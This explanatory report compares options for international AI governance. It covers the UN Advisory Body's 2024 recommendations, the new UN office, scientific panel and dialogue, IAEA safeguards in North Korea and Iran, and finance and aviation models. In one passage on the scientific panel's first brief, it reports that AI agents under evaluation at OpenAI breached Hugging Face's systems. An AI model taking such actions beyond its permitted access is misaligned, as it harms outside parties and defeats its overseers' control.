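# Steps from light coordination to an IAEA-style international AI agency, and the conditions for each

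## What the UN's advisers decided in 2024 and what has been set up since

In September 2024, a group of experts advising the United Nations on artificial intelligence (AI) recommended that the UN create a small AI office within its Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. They considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian sites to weapons. A similar agency for AI could require states or companies to disclose what they are doing, check the disclosures and impose consequences on those that break the rules. The office the experts recommended would only convene governments, support other bodies and give advice.

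The UN convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members were experts from government, companies and civil society in 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity. Its terms of reference included the "functions, forms and timelines" of a new international agency, so the members had to take a position on such an agency. Before doing so, they held more than 50 consultation sessions and received over 250 written submissions, according to the UN library's record of their report. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is a majority consensus, so members need not agree with every line.

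The report makes seven recommendations. Six are for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund and a framework for AI training data. The seventh is for the office, which was to be the "glue" between the others. It would support the other six initiatives, keep in touch with companies, civil society and academia, and advise the Secretary-General, borrowing staff from existing UN bodies where it could. The Advisory Body also sketched a first year of work, in which the office would help recruit the panel, support the dialogue (starting with how different jurisdictions set risk thresholds for AI) and design the fund, aiming to pay for the first projects within six months.

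The members reported hearing in their consultations that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency that could monitor AI, demand reports, verify them and enforce rules, and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They added that they had confined themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and that they were mindful of the UN system's shortcomings. The first reason concerns need, and new evidence of danger could overturn it. The others concern money, politics and time, and could remain despite such evidence, because a government may accept that a risk is grave and still refuse to pay for inspectors or admit them.

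The Advisory Body treated its answer as provisional, writing that "such calculations will change" if risks become more acute. It recalled that the world wars had led to the modern international system and that ever more powerful weapons had led to regimes limiting their spread, and it acknowledged that AI might eventually need more resources and authority than it was proposing. Most later discussion of an agency centers on the members' statement that governments might have to consider a stronger institution, holding all four powers, if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated".

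That sentence commits governments only to considering the matter, and it gives no measure of seriousness or concentration. "Concentrated" could mean that a few companies or states hold the dangerous capability, or that the harm would fall in one place. The first reading fits better with the rest of the text, where the members express concern about the disproportionate power of a handful of technology companies. The members did list some possible thresholds, including the prospect of uncontrollable systems, and they warned that waiting for the threat to emerge may mean responding too late. In the meantime, they proposed a "watching brief" in which experts would watch for emerging risks and the new scientific panel could commission research on when a stronger institution would be needed. Member states would decide whether to begin a formal process.

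The Advisory Body also did not think that a stronger institution should simply copy the IAEA. Under the bargain behind that agency, states would share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against further weapons. The bargain relied on nuclear technology having well-defined processes and specific materials, with much of it under state control, and on nuclear weapons being expensive to build and hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected weaponised AI to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. It also found the aviation and shipping organisations imperfect models, because civilian aircraft and ships are easy to tell from military ones, while civilian uses of general-purpose AI are not easy to tell from military uses.

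### An office, an agency and the law behind them

The difference between a Secretariat office and an agency is partly legal. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, can create, shrink or close an office by resolution, without ratification by national parliaments. The office's head answers to the Secretary-General, its tasks come from the Assembly, and its core money comes from the UN's regular budget, where it competes with the UN's other work. An agency such as the IAEA has its own founding treaty, which states choose to join. Its members elect a governing board and pay for a separate budget, and its director answers to them rather than to the Secretary-General. This gives an agency more independence and usually a longer life, but makes it much slower to create. The Advisory Body saw an advantage in an office because the UN's funding and administrative procedures were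 already in place.

An international agency does not necessarily have inspectors. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which works on technical standards, and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, each have their own treaty and budget, but neither has anything like the IAEA's nuclear inspections. In the debate over AI, "agency" normally implies a body that has some power to require others to provide information or act in certain ways, as well as a separate legal existence.

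A treaty binds the states that ratify it. One of the Advisory Body's precedents, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, is a treaty. Soft law consists of standards and commitments that are not legally binding, though a state or company that ignores them can lose reputation or business. The Advisory Body pointed to finance, where the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force, two bodies that set standards for national authorities, manage risk without treaties. General Assembly resolutions fall between the two categories. They can create UN bodies and settle the UN's budget, but those that address the conduct of states are generally recommendations.

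Two technical terms recur in the debate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Compute is expensive, and the Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run using rented processors.

### What the UN has set up since

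Governments took up part of the advice within weeks. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, with an annex called the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, which is not legally binding, the Assembly decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. It also asked the Secretary-General to propose an office "to facilitate system-wide coordination" on digital matters, according to the text reproduced in the UN's progress tracker, *Follow-up and review action 10*. The request builds on the existing office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy and does not single out AI.

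The result was the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which the Assembly approved on 24 December 2024 and which opened on 1 January 2025. UN ODET's *Who we are* lists its five tasks: advising UN leaders on technology, acting as the UN's advocate for digital cooperation, facilitating policy dialogue, strengthening coordination across the UN system and supporting the Compact. These are similar to the three tasks of 2024 but cover a much wider field, which also includes quantum technologies and data.

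The budget negotiations give some idea of how much governments would pay for even this. The Secretary-General asked for ten new posts in the office and the conversion of six posts that, according to a UN press account, had been funded from outside the regular budget. The Assembly's advisory committee on budgets opposed all ten new posts. *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, an account from the digital-policy project CADE, quotes the committee as wanting more justification, a clearer map of existing coordination bodies to avoid overlap, and a phased start, for which the conversions would suffice. The Assembly's main budget committee followed this guidance.

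The sums were small. The advisory committee's report to the UN puts the 2025 cost of all the Compact's new mandates at about $3.6 million. The Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million for the Pact as a whole. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that the Assembly approved seven new posts and $2.9 million, less than a thousandth of the total UN budget of $3.7 billion. The committee objected to duplication and thin justification, and it trimmed many other requests in the same report, so the episode should not be read as a vote against AI governance. Still, it supports what the Advisory Body had said about appetite, and an inspectorate would need far more than ten posts.

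ODET's work so far has been convening meetings and helping governments. At *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, its September conference in New York, it launched a method for taking a government from a first mandate to a costed national AI strategy. Lesotho was the first country to apply the method, starting with how to get access to compute when energy and water are short.

The scientific panel and the dialogue took longer because the Compact had left their design to further negotiation. The Assembly settled the design of both without a vote on 26 August 2025, in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose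 conflicts of interest. The Assembly appoints them from a list the Secretary-General recommends.

The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research in an annual report, and in shorter briefs when it sees the need. The resolution gives it no right to demand data from companies or governments, and confines both bodies to the non-military domain. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This is in tension with the watching brief of 2024, because the panel may report that a danger has grown but has little room to conclude that states should therefore build an agency.

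The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* less than four months later, on 1 July. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. On 21 September, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel announced its first thematic brief. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, and not only of how companies govern themselves. The panel can go little further than this because it is a non-prescriptive body. ODET coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, but does not direct its science, and the panel's findings do not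 need UN approval.

It is unclear whether that independence will last. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies rest on a fragile balance. Governments want assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and an institution that fails to balance the two loses its authority.

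The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Participation was wide for this field, since the Advisory Body had found two years earlier that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. But the participants agreed on little. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was a recurring theme. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements contained very little about a forum to keep AI development from becoming a risk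 to peace or security, which is the question that matters most for an agency.

The Dialogue cannot take binding decisions. Its two co-chairs (from El Salvador and Estonia for the first session) write a summary. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs have the harder job of consulting governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance.

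### The seven recommendations in December 2026

| Recommendation of 2024 | What exists |
|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Created August 2025. Annual report and occasional briefs; its mandate omits the quarterly digests proposed in 2024 |
| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Created August 2025. Meets once a year |
| 3. AI standards exchange | No provision in the 2025 resolution or among ODET's five tasks |
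| 4. Capacity development network | The Secretary-General announced a network in July 2026 |
| 5. Global fund for AI | The Secretary-General announced a fund in July 2026 |
| 6. Global AI data framework | No provision in the 2025 resolution, beyond open data as a topic for the Dialogue |
| 7. AI office in the Secretariat | Opened January 2025 as an office for digital technology in general |

Governments have carried out three of the seven recommendations, each in altered form. The network and the fund are at an earlier stage. Secretary-General António Guterres announced both at the Geneva session. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes building on them as a key task for his successor.

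The Advisory Body wanted governments to use the policy dialogue to voluntarily share serious AI incidents, those that had stretched or exceeded a state agency's capacity to respond. It compared this to what the IAEA does for nuclear safety and the World Health Organization does for disease. The UN General Assembly did not include incident-sharing among the Dialogue's listed subjects, although the general invitation to share "lessons learned" might cover it. The omission matters for the later steps because a voluntary exchange would have been the easiest way to begin collecting the evidence that the Advisory Body found lacking.

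The panel and the Dialogue also have no assured budget. In the resolution, the Assembly tells the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

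## What monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement mean

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement as powers that a stronger institution might need, but it did not define them. A government that accepts one of these powers has not agreed to the others, and an institution can hold one for decades without acquiring the next.

### The definitions

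Monitoring is the continuous collection of information about AI development and use, from any source. A monitoring body might read technical papers, study satellite images of data centres or interview engineers. It needs very little legal authority because it relies on public information and what people choose to tell it.

Reporting is a duty on states or companies to declare specified facts, such as a serious incident or a large training run (the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model). The duty puts them at fault if they leave information out. A company that omits a data centre from a compulsory declaration has broken a rule, whereas nobody has broken one if a monitoring body overlooks the same data centre.

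Verification is independent checking of whether declarations are true and whether states and companies are meeting their obligations. It usually requires access to places, records or people that the inspected party could otherwise refuse. Inspectors may find that a declaration is true, find that it is false, or be unable to tell. Much of the present dispute over Iran concerns what should follow when they are unable to tell.

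Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach, from bad publicity to loss of market access or sanctions. The precedents the Advisory Body cites cover most of that range. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, relies mainly on reputational pressure. States enforce the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) by restricting access to their markets. The IAEA is backed by the threat of UN Security Council action.

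Each of these powers can exist without the one after it. The IAEA has followed North Korea's nuclear programme for years through satellite images and public information, without declarations from North Korea. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but no inspectorate checks them. When the IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993, the Security Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. Enforcement can also happen without verification, since a government can punish another based on its own intelligence. Other governments then have to take its word for the breach, which is a large part of the case for inspectors.

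None of the four powers gives the accused party a chance to explain itself. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six models of governance, including the IAEA, and borrows a definition of accountability with three parts: information, debate and judgment. Debate means that a competent body can require someone to justify their conduct. Monitoring, reporting and verification supply information, and enforcement follows from judgment. At the IAEA, the debate happens in the Board of Governors, where 35 member states hear the evidence and the accused government's answer. An AI agency would need some equivalent, especially if its evidence were often ambiguous.

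### The functions the UN's advisers listed

In paragraph 209 of its report, the Advisory Body listed six functions an international AI agency could have. It drew them from the experience of several bodies, including the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

| Function in paragraph 209 | Power it calls for |
|---|---|
| Set standards and norms for AI safety | None of the four |
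| Watch AI systems that could endanger international peace or lead to grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law | Monitoring |
| Receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, and report on serious breaches | Reporting, if anyone has a duty to send the reports; verification, for the investigations; publicity, a mild form of enforcement |
| Verify that parties comply with international obligations | Verification |
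| Coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents | Enforcement, in part |
| Promote cooperation on peaceful uses of AI | None of the four |

Enforcement is the least developed of the four. The Advisory Body included it among the powers that might become necessary, but the closest function is to "coordinate" accountability, which leaves others to impose any consequences. Reporting can be mandatory or voluntary, and voluntary reports only give an agency another source for monitoring. Verification requires rules to check against, and no worldwide treaty yet limits what developers of frontier AI may build.

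### How the IAEA exercises each power

Many critics share the Advisory Body's doubts about comparing AI with nuclear technology. But Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity. The comparison supplies concepts precise enough to describe the differences, and learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. What inspection consists of is a separate question from whether inspectors could examine AI as they examine uranium.

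The legal basis is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III obliges them to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspections for nuclear material. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA counted 181 such agreements in force in September 2022.

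The daily routine starts with reporting. Each state keeps a national accounting system and uses it to declare its nuclear material and facilities to the agency, according to a safeguards tutorial by the non-profit NTI. Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should then hold 105. If inspectors measure only 104, the missing kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". The cause may be measurement error or residue in the pipes, or someone may have taken it. A small discrepancy isn't proof of any of these, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

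Verification starts with three kinds of inspection. Routine inspections check a state's declarations, and ad hoc inspections check its initial report and any changes since. The agency can also ask for a special inspection when it considers the state's information inadequate. Inspectors compare the design of a facility with the drawings the state submitted, to check that nobody has altered it for another use. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and surveillance equipment to show whether anyone has moved material since inspectors last measured it. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, the material closest to use in a weapon.

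A state can keep honest accounts and still have a secret plant elsewhere, a weakness that Iraq's hidden programme exposed in 1991. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, addresses this weakness. A state that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and its manufacture and export of related equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the state must also declare government-controlled fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit at short notice and collect environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared material. A state with a comprehensive agreement can decline the protocol, but if it adopts the protocol, it must accept all of these provisions. By September 2022, 141 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

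Inspectors report through the Director General to the Board of Governors, which votes on whether a state is in non-compliance. The decision is partly political because the governors represent governments. If the Board finds non-compliance, the IAEA's Statute requires it to report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute sets no firm timetable, and in Iran's case the Board waited almost 15 months. Four Western governments defended that delay as patience in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

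At that point the IAEA has few measures of its own left. The Board can withdraw the agency's technical help, and the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, can suspend a state's membership rights if the Board recommends it. Neither body can freeze assets, block trade or force a state to admit inspectors. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, can veto them.

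### What happens when consent is partial or withdrawn

All of this depends on the state's consent. A state chooses whether to join the NPT and whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, and inspectors can enter only if it lets them in. The definitions above are easiest to test on countries that have given only part of that consent or have withdrawn it.

The five nuclear-weapon states have accepted the least oversight. The NPT does not require them to accept safeguards, although all five have done so voluntarily. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* describes how each state offers a list of facilities, from which the IAEA selects some to inspect. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, notes that these arrangements cover civilian material and sites. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement, and it may choose which parts of the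 Additional Protocol to accept. Some of the resulting work is still substantial, such as the safeguards the IAEA applies to large amounts of plutonium in Britain.

This is real verification, but it shows only that particular material in particular buildings remains in peaceful use. It does not cover the country's weapons. The United States and China are both in this group, and companies there train most frontier models, so an AI agency that copied the nuclear arrangement exactly would leave out the countries where inspection matters most.

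North Korea consented to inspections and later withdrew its consent. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that their samples did not match its first declaration of plutonium. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA Board found the country in non-compliance in April 1993. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

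Only monitoring remains in North Korea. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* says that in 2020 the Director General was still reporting on the country's facilities from satellite images and public information. Without access, the agency could not confirm whether the facilities were operating or what they were for. A satellite image can show a new roof or a plume of steam, but not how much plutonium is inside. The agency has said that it is ready to return if North Korea asks.

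#### Iran in 2026

Iran is still in the treaty, and both the facts and the law are in dispute. IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran never declared, and Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with the investigation, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

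Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation under a new law, citing the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Some access returned after Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, and by November the IAEA (2025) had reported inspections at many of the undamaged facilities. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

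On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The previous referral, in 2006, led to a binding demand that Iran halt certain activities and then to several rounds of sanctions. The Council suspended those measures under a nuclear deal in 2015. They came back into force in 2025, although Russia and China dispute this. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that a repeat of 2006 is unlikely because Russia and China voted against the new referral and can veto new sanctions. The Council met on 27 October, when the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic.

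By mid-November, the IAEA still did not know what had happened to Iran's most sensitive material. Its last figure was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that it does not mean Iran has one. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors while the US president was threatening further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

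A state can report a site without inspectors being able to verify it. In June 2025, for example, Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started and had to cancel. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, argued to the Board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and that international law allows a state to suspend a treaty obligation in such circumstances. He pointed out that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. The four Western governments replied that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances, and that the IAEA now sees no technical or safety reason to stay away.

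Najafi's argument is strongest for periods of actual bombing, and it is stronger for verification than for reporting. Inspectors need safe passage to a damaged plant, but a written account of where the uranium went requires no travel, and Iran has not supplied one. It may fear that the information would help its enemies choose targets, and it has complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. These concerns are a reason for secrecy, but they do not make reporting impossible.

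Najafi also objected that the agency had never shown that Iran diverted any material, so there was no breach to remedy. The agency says it cannot verify that there has been no diversion. If a finding of non-compliance required proof of diversion, a state could avoid one by keeping inspectors out. Under the nuclear system, failure to cooperate is therefore itself a breach. A treaty on AI would need an explicit rule like this, because otherwise a company could protect itself by wiping its records.

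### Whether the IAEA failed

The usual defence of IAEA safeguards is that detecting violations is separate from enforcing the rules. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and the agency cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium. But inspectors caught a discrepancy in North Korea's declaration some 14 years before its first nuclear test, and they found traces of uranium in Iran. Governments, not inspectors, were responsible for deciding how to respond, and for long periods they could not agree.

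The defence is sound, but the two achievements depend on each other more than it implies. A government that expects no serious penalty can refuse access, which leaves the agency unable to detect anything new. Punishment severe enough to make the government stop cooperating can have the same effect. In Iran, the restored sanctions did not bring inspectors back to the damaged sites, and the bombing ended the continuous record the agency had built over years of inspections.

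*Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presents the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as proof that safeguards themselves have failed, and reports growing calls to reconsider membership of the NPT. Lawmakers had already submitted a bill to withdraw in September. The complaint is that a state can admit inspectors for decades and still have its inspected facilities bombed, and the distinction between detection and enforcement does not answer it. Safeguards agreements never promised protection from attack, but governments weigh what they get in return for openness. A government asked to disclose the location of its largest data centres would have reason to consider whether they might be attacked, as Iran's nuclear site at Isfahan was.

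### One training run under each power

Suppose a treaty requires companies to declare any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to carry out certain safety tests before starting it. A company in a member state has a data centre with 200,000 chips and plans a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The figures are invented to help show what an agency would know at each stage.

With monitoring alone, the agency would learn about the data centre from satellite images, planning applications, electricity contracts and perhaps a tip from another government. It could then estimate how much computing the site can do. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, all the chips together perform 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second, or about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> over 100 days. The agency would know that a run above the threshold was possible, but not whether the company was planning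 one. It could publish its estimate or write to the government, which would be free to ignore the letter.

Under a reporting duty, the company would send a declaration to its national regulator, which would pass it to the agency, much as states rather than power companies report to the IAEA. The declaration would give the site, the dates, the planned number of operations and the results of the safety tests. The agency could then compare the declared 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations with the possible 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would leave more than half of the capacity unexplained. The company may be using the rest to serve customers, leaving it idle, or training a second, undeclared model. The agency could ask, and the government would have to answer, but the agency would have only the company's word that the answer was true.

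Verification would let inspectors visit the site, count the chips, compare usage records with electricity consumption and examine the evidence that the tests took place. They might confirm the declaration, find a second run, or find that the records were too incomplete to support a conclusion. In each case they would report to the agency's governing board, but they could not halt the run, just as IAEA inspectors cannot shut down a reactor.

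If the inspectors reported a second, undeclared run, the board would hear the government's explanation and vote on whether there had been a breach. Enforcement could begin with publishing the finding and demanding that the company stop until it had done the tests. Only the home government could order the data centre to shut down, so most further measures would aim to change that government's mind. Other members might refuse to sell chips to the country or bar the company's products from their markets. The board might also refer the case to the Security Council, if the treaty allowed it. But if the company were American or Chinese, its government could veto any sanctions there, and the agency would have to rely on market access and reputation, as ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force do.

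## The institutional options between an office and an agency

Governments have created many kinds of institutions, mostly for finance, aviation and weapons, that fall between an office that convenes meetings and an agency with inspectors. The table ranks eight options by how much information each could require and how much a state or company would lose by refusing.

| Option | Who decides | Information it can require | Who can refuse, and at what cost | AI version in December 2026 |
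|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinating office | Its head, under the UN Secretary-General | None | Anyone, at no cost | UN ODET |
| 2. Scientific assessment and dialogue | Scientists write the findings and governments discuss them | None | Anyone, at the cost of some influence | The UN panel and Global Dialogue |
| 3. Network of testing institutes | Each government, for its own institute | None of its own | Companies and governments, at little cost | An international network, since 2024 |
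| 4. Incident reporting and risk warning | National authorities, by consensus | Members' data, on request | Member states, at the cost of criticism. Companies face national penalties | Reporting laws in the EU and California, but no international body |
| 5. Standards, peer review and public listing | Member governments, by consensus | Laws, statistics and interviews with officials | Any state, at the cost of a public listing and lost investment | None. Companies publish voluntary reports through the OECD |
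| 6. Audit and certification of regulators | An elected council sets standards, and each state controls its own market | A regulator's records | Any state, at the cost of lost markets | None. The EU controls access to its own market |
| 7. Treaty with limited inspections | The parties | Declarations, and access to agreed sites | States that do not join. A party that refuses may lose access to the other side's sites | None |
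| 8. Full agency | A governing board and a director | Declarations, records, and access to declared and suspected sites | States that stay out or defy the board, at the cost of sanctions or lost trade | None |

National testing institutes usually have no more power to demand information than the UN's office, panel and Dialogue. But companies let some institutes examine new models, which gives those institutes evidence that the UN bodies lack.

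### Testing institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing frontier AI in November 2023, and other countries followed. Their staff check whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to link such institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

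Each institute answers to its own government, and the network has no authority over its members, but it can bring their methods closer together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this could produce international rules without a treaty. If several institutes agree on the best way to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and each government then writes that procedure into its regulations, the procedure becomes an international standard. Companies have reason to support this because they would rather not repeat the same tests for a dozen governments.

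The network's weak point is access to companies' AI models. The British and American institutes have relied on voluntary agreements, so a company that stops cooperating loses little beyond some goodwill. The network also depends on its members' priorities. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute to emphasise security, and the United States replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "standards and innovation". The network then dropped "safety" from its own name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

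### Incident reports and warnings of wider risk

The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after losses at one country's banks had spread to other countries faster than regulators could follow. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. They decide by consensus, and the FSB's charter creates no legal obligations.

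National regulators first use their own legal powers to collect data from banks. A standing committee of the FSB pools what the members know and looks for weaknesses that cross borders. The FSB reports these to the G20's finance ministers and, with the IMF, briefs ministers confidentially on unlikely but severe dangers. If the members agree on a remedy, each national authority puts it into its own rules, and members later review one another's progress.

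This procedure can greatly affect individual companies. Every year the FSB names the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. National regulators then make those banks hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Governments could treat the largest AI developers similarly. An international body would publish a list of these developers, and each government would apply stricter testing and reporting rules to the listed companies in its territory.

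Banks report incidents to national regulators rather than to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In 2025 the FSB published a common format so that a bank hit by a cyberattack could give several countries the same information. In AI, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and a California law has imposed a similar duty since January 2026. No international body combines these reports and warns governments about patterns in them.

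The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a small move in that direction. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to accept outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without a deadline, a signatory could withhold an alert for months and still say it meant to share it.

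### Peer review and public lists

Few governments ignore the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989. It now has 40 recommendations on what national laws against money laundering should contain. A review goes as follows:

1. A country sends its laws, its statistics and an account of how it enforces the rules to a team of officials from other countries.
2. The team visits the country and interviews regulators, police and banks.
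3. It grades the country on each of the 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of whether the laws work in practice.
4. FATF's members discuss the draft, adopt it by consensus and publish it.
5. A country with poor grades has about a year to improve. If it does too little, it must agree to a plan with deadlines, and FATF adds it to a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.
6. Reviewers visit again before the country can leave the list. FATF keeps a separate "black list" for the worst cases, such as North Korea, and calls on all states to take protective measures against them.

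Banks do most of the enforcing. Their regulators can fine them for handling dirty money, so they treat customers from a listed country as risky. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF puts it on the grey list. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that many states that are not full members adopt FATF's standards because they see them as in their own interest.

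FATF has been more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF has never put the country on its grey list. Such leniency would matter more for frontier AI, which comes mostly from the United States and China, than it does for money laundering, which tends to move to small and weakly regulated countries.

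An AI version would also need a counterpart to the banks. Cloud providers and chip sellers could become wary of customers from a listed country, but probably only if their own governments penalised them for carelessness. The closest existing scheme is run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Since 2025 the scheme has published companies' voluntary answers to questions about how they follow a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, but it does not review governments or list failures.

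### Audits backed by market access

Airlines depend on foreign governments trusting their home regulator. Under the 1944 convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), each state licenses its own airlines, aircraft and pilots. Other states must recognise the aircraft and pilot licences if the issuing regulator meets ICAO's minimum standards. A council of 36 elected states adopts these standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that cannot meet a standard may opt out, but it must notify ICAO, which then informs the other states.

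Since 1999 ICAO has audited every member's regulator. Its auditors examine laws, staffing and records, and the state then submits a plan to correct any failings. If a regulator leaves a serious danger unresolved, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, and each government decides whether to restrict flights from the country.

In 2015, after ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had licensed airlines without adequate checks, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. The United States later lowered its own rating of the regulator, which ruled out new Thai routes to America. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and examined its airlines again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025.

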